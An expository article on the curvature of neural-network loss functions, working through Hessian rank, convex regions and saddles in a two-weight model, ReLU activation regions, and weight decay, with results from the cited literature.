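# Convex Regions and Hessian Rank in Neural-Network Loss Functions

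## The Hessian, its rank and a loss with two weights

The Hessian of a neural network's loss function is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. It describes how the loss curves around a given setting of the weights, just as the second derivative of a function of one variable shows whether its graph bends up, bends down or is straight. The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. Training a network is a search for weights with a low loss, and much of the classical theory of such searches assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, at least near its lowest point. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that networks with more weights than they need to fit their data generally violate this assumption in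 every neighbourhood of their best weights, however small.

### Basic terms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of simple steps, and the weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so positive values pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs, or targets, on the training examples.

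The gradient is the list of the loss's first derivatives, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, multiplies the gradient by a small number called the step size, subtracts the result from the weights, recomputes the gradient at the new weights, and repeats. A step leaves the weights unchanged only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero.

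For a network with n weights, the Hessian is a symmetric n × n matrix. It has n perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions along which multiplying by the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips a vector. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the second derivative of the loss along that direction. The loss bends upward where the eigenvalue is positive and downward where it is negative. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The kernel is the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero, so the rank and the dimension of the kernel add up to n.

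A function is convex on a region if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The region must contain the segment between any two of its points. A smooth loss is convex exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in the region, and strongly convex when every eigenvalue there stays above some fixed positive number. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, apply these two tests to small ReLU networks.

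A local minimum is a point with no lower loss in some neighbourhood, and a global minimum has the lowest loss of all. A saddle is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, classify saddles as strict if the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue and non-strict if it has none. The Hessian at a non-strict saddle has some zero eigenvalues, and any direction in which the loss decreases can be found only from higher derivatives. For example, the first and second derivatives of w³ are both zero at w = 0, but the function decreases to the left.

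### A network with two weights

The network f(x) = abx multiplies its input x by a weight b and the result by a weight a. Rister and Rubin (2016) use it in *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* to show that a network need not be convex as a function of all its weights at once. The ReLU network a·max(0, bx) equals abx whenever bx is positive, so the calculations below also hold there.

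Let the loss be L = (ab − t)²/2, where t is the target. This is the squared error on a single example with input 1 and output t. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, point out that fitting abx to any number of examples gives the same loss after rescaling and removing a constant. Expanding the squared error shows that t is then the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, which is the sum of the products of inputs and outputs divided by the sum of the squared inputs. A target of zero then means that the inputs carry no linear information about the outputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, show that for certain starting weights, a linear network with one hidden layer splits into independent pairs of numbers, and each pair follows gradient descent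 on a loss of this form.

The first derivatives are

∂L/∂a = b(ab − t) and ∂L/∂b = a(ab − t).

Both vanish where ab = t, and they also vanish at a = b = 0. There are no other critical points. Differentiating again gives b² for the second derivative in a and a² for the one in b. The mixed derivative takes the product rule: the derivative of b(ab − t) with respect to b is (ab − t) + ab, or 2ab − t. The Hessian is therefore

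H = [ b², 2ab − t ; 2ab − t, a² ],

with the semicolon separating its two rows.

The diagonal entries are squares, so neither can be negative. The loss is therefore convex in either weight when the other is fixed. Rister and Rubin prove a general version of this for ReLU networks, where the loss is piecewise convex in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are fixed. Any non-convexity in the two-weight loss comes from the off-diagonal entry, which matters only when both weights change at once.

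### The valley and the saddle at t = 1

Set t = 1. The global minima, where the loss is zero, form the hyperbola ab = 1, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. On this curve the off-diagonal entry 2ab − 1 equals 1, and the determinant a²b² − 1 equals 0. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and the trace is their sum, so the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², and the Hessian has rank 1.

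The nonzero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (b, a), the gradient of the product ab, which points straight up the valley wall. The zero eigenvalue belongs to (a, −b), which points along the valley floor. Beneventano and Woodworth write the same Hessian as the outer product of (b, a) with itself, which makes it clear that the rank is 1. The formulas for wider linear networks in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) also reduce to these entries, b², a² and ab, when each layer has a single weight.

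Every point of the valley is degenerate, meaning that the gradient is zero and the Hessian has a nonzero vector in its kernel. Here the kernel direction is also a flat direction, meaning that it is tangent to a curve along which the loss is constant, because multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number does not change their product. A kernel direction is not always flat. For example, the function w⁴ has a zero second derivative at w = 0, so its kernel there is the whole line, but it has no flat direction because it increases on both sides of 0.

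The Hessian's rank doesn't measure how steep the valley's walls are. At a = b = 1 the nonzero eigenvalue is 2, its smallest value in the valley, and at a = 10, b = 0.1 it is 100.01. The Hessian has rank 1 at both points, and the loss and the function the network computes are also the same.

At the origin, by contrast, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. Along the line b = a, with both weights equal to s, the loss is 1/2 − s² + s⁴/2, which initially falls as s moves away from 0. Along the line b = −a, with a = s, the loss is 1/2 + s² + s⁴/2, which rises. Gradient descent with small steps converges to the origin if it starts exactly on the line b = −a, but such starts are exceptional. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, prove that for smooth losses whose gradient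 does not change too fast, gradient descent with a random start and a small enough step size converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. The theorem covers only where the method ends up, so a trajectory that avoids the saddle may still spend a long time near it.

Adding a third weight makes the saddle at the origin non-strict. For the network abcx and the loss (abc − 1)²/2, every term of the Hessian contains a weight as a factor, so all second derivatives are zero at the origin. With all three weights equal to s, the loss is 1/2 − s³ + s⁶/2, which decreases as s increases from 0, but its first nonzero derivative at s = 0 is the third. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) gives the general derivation for linear networks. At the origin, the Hessian has both positive and negative eigenvalues if there is one hidden layer, and is the zero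 matrix if there are more.

### Where the two-weight loss is convex

The determinant of the Hessian factors for every t:

a²b² − (2ab − t)² = (t − ab)(3ab − t).

The sum of the eigenvalues, a² + b², is never negative, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue exactly where this determinant is below zero. For t above 0, both factors are positive when ab lies strictly between t/3 and t. When ab equals t/3 or t, one factor is zero, and so is one eigenvalue. Everywhere else the factors have opposite signs, and the Hessian has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The loss is therefore free of negative curvature only in the band t/3 ≤ ab ≤ t, which has two pieces, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

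Each factor appears in the curvature vᵀHv along a particular direction v. Along v = (a, b), which scales both weights up together, the curvature is 2ab(3ab − t). Along v = (a, −b), which rebalances the weights by enlarging one and shrinking the other, it is 2ab(t − ab). Both are positive inside the band. Below the band, the loss curves downward under joint scaling because the negative curvature around the saddle at the origin extends into this region. Above the band, it curves downward along the rebalancing direction, which is flat on the valley floor.

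At t = 1, the smaller eigenvalue of the Hessian changes sign across the valley. At a = b = 0.9, the diagonal entries are 0.81 and the off-diagonal entry is 0.62, so the eigenvalues are 0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19 and 0.81 + 0.62 = 1.43. At a = b = 1.1, the entries are 1.21 and 1.42, so the eigenvalues are −0.21 and 2.63. The minimum at a = b = 1 lies between the two points.

All the minima lie on the upper edge of the band, so any neighbourhood of a minimum includes points with ab above 1. The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at those points, so the loss is not convex on the neighbourhood. A more elementary argument gives the same result. The loss is zero at the minima (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.158. Choosing minima that are closer together makes the loss at the midpoint smaller but never zero, because the midpoint of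 two points on one branch of the hyperbola always has a product above 1.

Liu and colleagues generalize this. The minimizers of a convex function on a convex region form a convex set, so a curved set of minima rules out local convexity. They also give a Hessian argument for a network f fitting one target. The loss's Hessian is the outer product of the gradient of f with itself, which has rank at most 1, plus the prediction error times the Hessian of f. If the gradient of f is not zero at the solution, the error takes both signs nearby. If the Hessian of f also has rank above 1, one of the two signs must give the loss's Hessian a negative eigenvalue. For f = ab, the Hessian of f has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the calculation with (a, −b) shows that negative curvature appears where the network overshoots its target.

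The loss can be strongly convex on small discs inside the band, but those discs never contain a minimum. At a = b = √(t/2), the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is zero and both eigenvalues equal t/2, which is the largest value the smaller eigenvalue takes anywhere in the plane. When the weights are very unequal, the smaller eigenvalue is close to zero. For example, at t = 1, a = 0.1 and b = 9, the product ab = 0.9 is inside the band, but the smaller eigenvalue is only about 0.002. The band is also curved, so a segment between two of its points can leave it, and the loss is not convex over the band as a whole.

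### A target of zero

Changing the size of a positive target t only rescales the loss landscape. In *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, Moon (2026) divides both weights by the square root of the target, which reduces every positive target to 1. A negative target gives the same landscape with the sign of one weight reversed. A target of t = 0 cannot be rescaled this way, and its landscape is different in kind.

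As t shrinks toward 0, the convex band approaches the axes. Along the line a = b > 0, the band runs from √(t/3) to √t, which is 0.577 to 1 when t is 1 and 0.058 to 0.1 when t is 0.01. The largest value of the smaller eigenvalue is t/2, which also goes to 0. At t = 0 the loss is a²b²/2 and the determinant is −3a²b². The determinant is negative everywhere off the axes, so the band has collapsed onto them and the loss is not convex on any region with positive area. Safran and colleagues plot x²y², which is twice this loss, to illustrate a global minimum without a convex neighbourhood.

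The minima now form the two coordinate axes. At a point (a, 0) away from the origin, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and a² and rank 1, as in the valley at t = 1. The line of minima is straight here, so the argument from a curved valley does not apply. The loss is still not convex nearby, because the smaller eigenvalue is about −0.029 at both (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1).

At the crossing all entries of the Hessian are zero. The origin, which was a strict saddle with a Hessian of rank 2 at t = 1, is now a global minimum with a Hessian of rank 0. The kernel is the whole plane, but the loss is flat only along the axes. When both weights equal s, for example, the loss is s⁴/2, which increases away from the origin even though its second derivative there is zero.

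The rank changes because the gradient of the product, (b, a), vanishes only at the origin. When the target is nonzero, the origin is not a solution, so the gradient of the product is nonzero at every minimum and contributes one direction of curvature. MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025) show in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* that the minima also form smooth surfaces for every nonzero target when the product has any number of weights. When the target is zero, the solution set passes through the origin, where the network's output does not respond to first order to either weight, and the rank drops there. This is the simplest case of a special target lowering the rank of the Hessian.

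### Three separate questions

Whether the loss is convex near a point, in how many directions it curves there, and whether training slows down nearby are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse.

Convexity depends on a whole neighbourhood, so the Hessian at a single point may not establish it. For both t = 1 and t = 0, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at any minimum of the two-weight loss, but none of these minima has a convex neighbourhood. The Hessian at a minimum guarantees a convex neighbourhood only when all its eigenvalues are positive, because eigenvalues vary continuously and so stay positive nearby. Safran and colleagues find this case in a ReLU network that learns to imitate another ReLU network with the same number of units and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. Adding one unit to the learning network destroys the convexity.

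Liu and colleagues note that the Hessian has rank at most n at a minimum that fits n target values exactly, so there are at most n curved directions however many weights the network has. The two-weight network has one target, and its Hessian has rank 1 at every minimum except the crossing. For a product of p weights with a nonzero target, the Hessian also has rank 1 at the minima, which leaves p − 1 directions in the kernel.

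The speed of training depends on the size of the gradient relative to the remaining loss. For the two-weight loss, the squared length of the gradient equals 2(a² + b²)L. Near the valley at t = 1, a² + b² is never much below 2, so the squared gradient is never much below 4L. Liu and colleagues use a condition of this type, called PL* after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the loss. If it holds on a large enough ball around the starting point, gradient descent converges exponentially fast, even without convexity. Beneventano and Woodworth prove exponential convergence for the two-weight loss and its wider versions with a suitable step size, even though the condition fails at the origin.

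When t = 1, the factor a² + b² is tiny near the origin while the loss is still about 1/2, so gradient descent is slow there even though the Hessian has its full rank of 2. When t = 0, the origin is a minimum, where the factor is zero and the Hessian has rank 0. Gradient descent along the line b = a converges to this minimum more slowly than any exponential rate.

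## Convexity within one activation region of a ReLU network

The two-weight loss is not convex because the network multiplies its weights together, but with the output weight a fixed, the loss is a parabola in b. A ReLU network with many neurons has a similar property when training changes only its hidden layer. However, each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, and the formula for the loss changes whenever a neuron switches on or off for a training input. The loss is therefore convex within each region of weight space where no neuron switches, and the training inputs determine where these regions lie.

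### How the training inputs divide weight space

Consider a network with one hidden layer of K ReLU neurons. Neuron j has an output weight v_j and a weight vector w_j with m entries, one for each input coordinate. Given an input x, it computes max(0, w_j·x), where w_j·x is the dot product. The network outputs the sum of v_j max(0, w_j·x) over all the neurons. Neuron j is on for a training input x_i if w_j·x_i is positive, and off otherwise.

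For one neuron, the equation w·x_i = 0 describes a flat surface through the origin of its weight space, a line when m = 2 and a plane when m = 3. The neuron is on for x_i on one side of this surface and off on the other. The N training inputs give N such surfaces, which cut the weight space into cones. An activation region consists of one cone for each neuron. Within the region, each neuron stays on for a fixed set of training inputs. The region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces.

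Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, give the number of regions. Suppose that in every set of m or fewer inputs, no input is a weighted sum of the others. One neuron then has

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, m−1)]

cones, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A layer of K neurons has this number to the power K. With 1,000 inputs in ten dimensions, a single neuron already has about 5 × 10²¹ cones.

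### The loss inside one region

Inside a region, neuron j contributes v_j(w_j·x_i) to the output for each input x_i that turns it on, and nothing for the others. With the output weights fixed, the outputs are linear in the hidden weights. Join the K weight vectors into one vector w with Km entries. Let Z be the matrix whose row i contains v_j x_i in the columns of each neuron that is on for x_i, and zeros elsewhere. The N outputs are then the entries of Zw. If y is the vector of targets, the squared loss is

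L(w) = |Zw − y|² / (2N),

and its Hessian is ZᵀZ/N, where Zᵀ is the transpose of Z. The Hessian does not depend on w, so the loss has the same curvature everywhere in the region. Along a direction u the curvature is |Zu|²/N, which cannot be negative, so the loss is convex on the region.

The Hessian has the same rank as Z, so its rank is at most N, the number of inputs, and at most Km, the number of hidden weights. Its kernel consists of the vectors u with Zu = 0. Moving the weights along such a vector leaves the output for every training input unchanged, at least until the weights reach the border of the region. Unlike in the general case, every kernel direction is therefore flat within the region.

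### Three inputs and two neurons

Take the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two neurons whose output weights are both 1. Let w₁ = (1, 1), so the first neuron is on for all three inputs. If the second neuron is also on for all three, then

Z = [ 1, 0, 1, 0 ; 0, 1, 0, 1 ; 1, 1, 1, 1 ],

with a row for each input and two columns for each neuron. The last row is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. The network computes (w₁ + w₂)·x for these inputs, and only the sum of the weight vectors matters. Adding a vector to w₁ and subtracting it from w₂ has no effect on the loss.

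If the second neuron is on only for (1, 0), the rows of Z become (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). They are linearly independent, so the rank is 3. The only kernel direction changes the second entry of w₂, which the network multiplies by the zero in (1, 0). If the second neuron is off for all three inputs, its columns are zero, so the rank is 2 and w₂ can move in any direction without changing the loss.

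| Inputs that turn on the second neuron | Example of w₂ | Rank of the Hessian | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.00, 0.67 |
| only (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 3 | 1.08, 0.52, 0.07 |
| none | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.00, 0.33 |

The formula for the number of regions gives six cones for each neuron here, and 36 regions for the pair. Two of the eight conceivable on-off patterns for one neuron never occur, because a neuron that is on for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be on for their sum, and a neuron that is off for both must be off for the sum. The Hessian has rank 3 in 14 of the 36 regions, rank 2 in 15, rank 1 in six, and rank 0 in the one where both neurons are off for every input. The loss is continuous across the borders between regions, but the rank can jump there, for example from 3 to 2 when w₂ moves from (1, −2) to (−1, −2).

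### Training every layer at once

Training normally changes the output weights too, and the outputs then contain products of trained weights. The smallest example is the two-weight loss with b > 0, which has one neuron, one input and a single activation region. For a positive target t, its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue unless ab lies between t/3 and t. Staying inside one region therefore doesn't make the loss convex in all the weights together.

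Rister and Rubin derive a weaker guarantee for gradient descent from the fact that the loss is piecewise convex in each layer separately. They call a point a partial minimum if no change to a single layer lowers the loss within the region. If gradient descent converges to a point where the loss is smooth, or stays inside one region from some step onward, its limit is a partial minimum. A partial minimum need not be a local minimum. At the origin of the two-weight loss with t = 1, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at 1/2, so the origin is a partial minimum even though it is a strict saddle.

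Gradient descent can do worse when it converges to a point on the border of a region. Rister and Rubin give the example min(x, x⁴), which equals x⁴ between 0 and 1 and x elsewhere. Gradient descent with small steps that starts between 0 and 1 approaches 0, the lowest point of that piece, but the function keeps decreasing to the left of 0. They also show that a single ReLU neuron with squared error can have local minima whose losses are arbitrarily far apart, depending on the training data, so convexity within each region does not limit how much the minimum losses of different regions differ.

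### The hinge loss has no curved minima

The shape of the loss inside a region also depends on how it measures errors. For a label y of 1 or −1 and an output f, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf), which is zero when yf ≥ 1 and linear in f otherwise. Laurent and von Brecht (2018) analyse deep ReLU networks with this loss in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*. Because the hinge loss is a ReLU applied to 1 − yf, they define smaller regions in which the set of examples with a positive loss is also constant.

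Inside such a region, the loss is a linear function of any one layer's weights, plus a constant, when the other layers are fixed. The second derivative with respect to each weight is therefore zero, so the Hessian has a zero diagonal and its eigenvalues add up to zero. This means the Hessian is either zero or has eigenvalues of both signs. Laurent and von Brecht conclude that a local minimum can lie inside a region only if the loss is constant there, and that all other local minima lie on the borders between regions.

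In the two-weight network a·max(0, b) with label 1, the hinge loss for b > 0 is 1 − ab where ab < 1 and 0 where ab > 1. Where the loss is 1 − ab, its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Where b < 0, the neuron is off and the loss is 1. Every point in the two regions of constant loss is a local minimum, but the points with b < 0 are not global minima.

Laurent and von Brecht call a minimum flat if it lies in a constant region or on its border, and sharp otherwise. They prove that sharp minima always have positive loss. For fully connected networks with leaky ReLUs, whose slope for negative inputs is small and positive instead of zero, they also prove that flat minima have zero loss for all but exceptional data. The example with b < 0 shows that this can fail for ordinary ReLUs. For ordinary ReLUs with one hidden layer and two classes that a hyperplane can separate, the bad minima are those at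 which some training examples activate no hidden neuron. At every local minimum, flat or sharp, the Hessian either is zero or does not exist, so its rank cannot distinguish good minima from bad ones.

### What a minimum inside a region is worth

Squared error does allow isolated minima inside regions. Bo Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 1*, proves that even when training changes both layers, a local minimum in the interior of a region has the lowest loss in that region. The result covers any loss that is convex in the network's output.

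The proof replaces the weights of each neuron with the product R_j = v_j w_j. Within a region, the outputs are linear in these products, so the loss is convex in them. In the two-weight network, the loss is convex in the product ab but not in a and b. A convex function has its lowest value wherever its gradient is zero, so the proof only has to show that the gradient with respect to each R_j is zero at a local minimum. If v_j is not zero, this follows because the gradient with respect to w_j is v_j times the gradient with respect to R_j. If v_j is zero, small changes to w_j do not affect the loss, so all nearby values of w_j also give local minima. At each of them, the derivative with respect to v_j is zero, and this derivative is the dot product of w_j and the gradient with respect to R_j. Since this dot product is zero for every nearby w_j, the gradient with respect to R_j must be zero.

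However, a region may contain no local minimum. The formula for the loss in a region is defined for all weights, and its lowest point may lie outside that region. Bo Liu gives an example with one neuron, an output weight of 1 and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both targets are 1, the weight vector (1, 1) fits them exactly and lies in the region where the neuron is on for both inputs. If the second target is −1 instead, the formula for that region has its lowest point at (1, −1), where the neuron is off for (0, 1), so the region contains no local minimum.

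The same thing happens with the three inputs and two neurons above, in the region where w₂ is on only for (1, 0). The Hessian has rank 3 there, so the formula can fit any three targets exactly. For targets 1, 1 and 1.5 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the solutions are w₁ = (0.5, 1) and w₂ = (0.5, s) with s < −0.5. They lie inside the region and form a half-line along the kernel direction. For targets 1, 1 and 3, the formula requires the first entry of w₂ to be −1, which would turn the neuron off at (1, 0). The loss in the region therefore approaches its infimum, 1/18, only as the weights approach the border, and never reaches it.

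Some local minima lie on the borders between activation regions. Bo Liu shows that at a minimum where a single neuron's weights lie on the border that one input defines, the gradients with respect to those weights on the two sides must be perpendicular to the border and point away from it, so that the loss rises on either side. The loss has a kink at such a minimum, so it has no Hessian there.

### How many regions have no bad minima

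If Z has rank N, the interior of the region contains no bad local minima, meaning local minima whose loss is above the global minimum. With the output weights fixed, the gradient Zᵀ(Zw − y)/N is zero at any critical point. Because the rows of Z are linearly independent, this can happen only if every prediction error is zero. Karhadkar and colleagues state this for general models, with the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs in place of Z. In the example with 36 regions, the 14 regions of rank 3 therefore have no bad local minima in their interiors, whatever the targets.

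Larger networks have a much higher share of such regions. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that, for almost every dataset and all but a fraction ε of the 2^(NK) conceivable activation patterns, every critical point with nonzero output weights inside the region is a global minimum. The theorem requires Km to be at least N and K to be at least some constant times log(N/(εm)). A large square matrix of random zeros and ones is very unlikely to be singular, and the proof uses this to show that the derivative matrix reaches rank N for most patterns.

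Many of the conceivable patterns may not occur, as with two of the eight patterns for one neuron in the example, so a theorem about most conceivable patterns could miss most of the real regions. This problem does not arise when m is at least N and the inputs are in general position, because every pattern then occurs. For inputs with a single coordinate, Karhadkar and colleagues count only the real regions and use neurons with biases, which are constants added to their weighted sums. They find that 2N log(N/ε) neurons are enough, or about 1,800 for 100 inputs and ε = 0.01. They also prove that most regions contain global minima if the numbers of positive and negative output weights are each at least of order N log(N/ε). Under further assumptions on the data, they show that regions with bad minima also take up a small share of the volume of weight space.

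A region without bad minima may have no minima at all, and this seems to be typical where training starts. Bo Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 2*, tested networks with ten hidden neurons on two tasks of 200 images each: telling handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. For each of several biases, Liu drew random weights 100 times for MNIST and ten times for CIFAR-10, then used a linear program to check whether the lowest points of the loss formula for the starting region lay inside that region. They never did unless all neurons were off for all images, in which case the loss was constant at 1. Gradient descent left its starting region in every trial except those with all neurons off.

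These regions are small. Bo Liu sampled regions for a single neuron and averaged the diameters of the bounded ones. For MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the average was 2.69 with 200 images and 0.37 with 2,000. For random data with three coordinates, it fell from 0.094 to 0.009. The Hessian formula for one region therefore describes only a short stretch of training.

### Milne's theorem on weight decay

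Weight decay adds (d/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, for some strength d > 0. This adds d to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it can cancel negative curvature when all the layers train together, as long as its magnitude is less than d. Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, uses this to find a set of weights on which the regularized loss is strongly convex within each region.

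The theorem covers ReLU networks with any number H of hidden layers, a single output, squared error and no biases. Let ℓ(W) be the loss without decay at weights W, let r be an upper bound on the length of the training inputs, and let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix of any one layer can stretch a vector. For any θ between 0 and d, let U be the set of weights with

√ℓ(W) · ‖W‖^(H−1) < (d − θ) / (√2 · H(H+1) · r).

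At every point of U, within each activation region, all eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with weight decay are at least θ. If the weights stay below a fixed size, the condition for being in U is that the training error is small enough. With one hidden layer, this condition does not depend on the size of the weights.

To prove this, Milne bounds the curvature of the undecayed loss from below. In one region, the output is a product of the layers' weight matrices, with zeros for the neurons that are off. Along a direction of length 1, the second derivative of the loss is an average over the inputs of two terms: the square of the output's first derivative, which is never negative, and the prediction error times the output's second derivative. The output's second derivative is a sum of H(H+1) terms, one for each ordered pair of different layers, each at most r‖W‖^(H−1) in absolute value.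 The average size of the errors is at most √(2ℓ). The curvature is therefore at least −√2·H(H+1)·r·‖W‖^(H−1)·√ℓ, which is above −(d − θ) in U. The decay adds d, so the curvature of the decayed loss is above θ.

Any critical point in U at which the loss is differentiable is therefore an isolated local minimum. U may not be convex, so the line segment between two of its points can leave U even within one activation region.

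### Weight decay in the two-weight loss

With weight decay d, the two-weight loss for a positive target t is (ab − t)²/2 + d(a² + b²)/2. The curvature of the first term is never below −|ab − t|, so the Hessian is positive definite wherever |ab − t| < d. Milne's inequality gives a strip half as wide, |ab − t| < (d − θ)/2, because the general proof uses a looser bound.

If d is below t, the minima are at a = b = √(t − d) and at the same point with both signs reversed. The diagonal entries of the Hessian there are both t and the off-diagonal entry is t − 2d. The eigenvalues are

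2(t − d) along (1, 1) and 2d along (1, −1).

Without decay, the minima form a valley and the Hessian there has rank 1. With decay, the valley floor slopes down to the point where the two weights are equal, and the Hessian there has rank 2. For t = 1 and d = 0.1, its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2.

As d increases to t, the two minima move to the origin and merge. At d = t, the Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and 2t, so its rank drops to 1. Along the line a = b = s, the loss is t²/2 + s⁴/2, which rises away from the origin although its second derivative there is zero. For larger d, the origin is the only minimum, with eigenvalues d − t and d + t, and the rank is 2 again. Weight decay thus raises the rank at every strength except d = t.

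The minimum for d < t lies outside Milne's set. Its product ab is t − d, so the error is exactly d, twice what the inequality allows even when θ is close to 0. Something similar holds for every network that the theorem covers. Scaling one layer by a factor c multiplies all the outputs by c. At a nonzero minimum, the benefit of a slightly larger layer must balance the extra penalty, and working this out for each layer gives

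√ℓ(W) · ‖W‖^(H−1) ≥ d / (√2 · r).

This is at least H(H+1) times the limit for U, so the only minimum U can contain is the one with all weights zero. The set also includes any weights that fit the data exactly, but the penalty pulls the weights from these points towards smaller ones.

The eigenvalue 2d has a counterpart in wider networks. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged, so without decay the loss has a flat direction. At a minimum of the decayed loss, the curvature along this direction is 2d for every neuron whose weights are not zero, as long as the loss is smooth there. In linear networks, some flat directions remain even with decay, because rotating a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the outputs nor the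 sum of the squared weights. Milne uses such rotations to prove that if every hidden layer of a linear network has more than one neuron, the decayed loss has no nonzero critical points in U.

Degenerate minima of this kind need not slow training if the loss rises quadratically in the other directions. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves, under certain conditions, that near the critical points of the decayed loss, the distance to the nearest critical point is at most a constant times the length of the gradient. Without such conditions, the bound can fail. For the two-weight loss at d = t, the gradient on the line a = b = s has length √2·s³ while the distance to the origin is √2·s, so no constant works near the origin.

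### Curvature along the training path

The 2019 published version of Milne's paper includes a test of how much of training takes place inside U. The task was to learn the function x/4 from 100 points between −1 and 1, using two hidden neurons and a weight decay of 0.4. Over 1,000 random starts, an average of 87.2% of the fall in the decayed loss came after gradient descent first entered U, with a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points. But this decay is too strong for the network to learn anything. A nonzero solution exists only if d is below about 1/24. This threshold is the target's slope, 1/4, times 1/6, the average of x² over the data when negative inputs are counted as zero. At 0.4, the only minimum is at zero weights, so the result describes a network whose weights are shrinking to zero.

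For larger networks, Milne found that the inequality was difficult to satisfy while still getting good test performance. In the image experiments, Milne therefore measured curvature directly, and used cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. Computing the whole Hessian would have taken too much computation, so Milne computed only the curvature along the gradient, which takes two backward passes. Milne then calculated the share of the decrease in loss that came after this curvature became positive and stayed positive. This share averaged 0.80 for a small convolutional network on MNIST, and 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for a 22-layer network with batch normalization.

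Positive curvature along the gradient is a much weaker condition than convexity. For example, the Hessian of the two-weight loss with t = 1 and no decay has a negative eigenvalue at a = b = 1.1, but the gradient there points along the direction of positive curvature, so a test along the gradient does not detect it. The test also does not cover the borders between regions, where the loss can have a downward kink. Milne proves that if the curvature along the gradient stays above a positive constant on a smooth stretch of training with infinitesimally small steps, the length of the gradient shrinks exponentially.

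*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports experiments from 2022 on a regression task and on several networks for CIFAR-10. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was almost always negative throughout training, but it was small in magnitude compared with the largest. Yunis also compared pairs of possible updates from the same weights, each using a different batch of data. Throughout training, the loss was almost always convex along the line between the two resulting sets of weights.

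Yunis also trained several copies of a network from a shared early point, with the data in a different order for each. If the copies separated late enough, random weighted averages of their final weights had a lower loss than the copies. The distances between the copies were about as large as the distance the weights moved in training, so the averages presumably lie in many different activation regions. The convexity of the squared loss in a single region cannot explain this result. The result is also not evidence that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues between the copies, since convexity implies a low loss at the averages but non-convex functions can have one too.

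Optimization methods have begun to use positive curvature along the path. Bu and Xu (2024), in *Gradient descent with generalized Newton's method*, compute the loss one step forward and one step backward along the planned update, and fit a parabola through these two values and the current loss. If the parabola curves upward and fits closely, they move the step size towards the value that reaches its minimum. Otherwise they leave the step size unchanged. The method needs no information about the other directions in weight space.

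Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, go further and argue that training becomes weakly convex after a short initial period. Their evidence comes from loss curves. For a convex loss with a constant step size η, standard theory bounds the loss of the averaged weights after T steps by

L* + D²/(2Tη) + ηG²/2,

where L* is the lowest loss, D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum and G bounds the size of the gradients. Bu and colleagues take a version of this bound that covers each single step and any schedule of step sizes, and replace L*, D and G by numbers that they fit to the data. They fitted these numbers on half of the training steps and predicted the loss on the other half. The predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variance for an image classifier, ResNet18, and for the 124-million-weight language model GPT-2.

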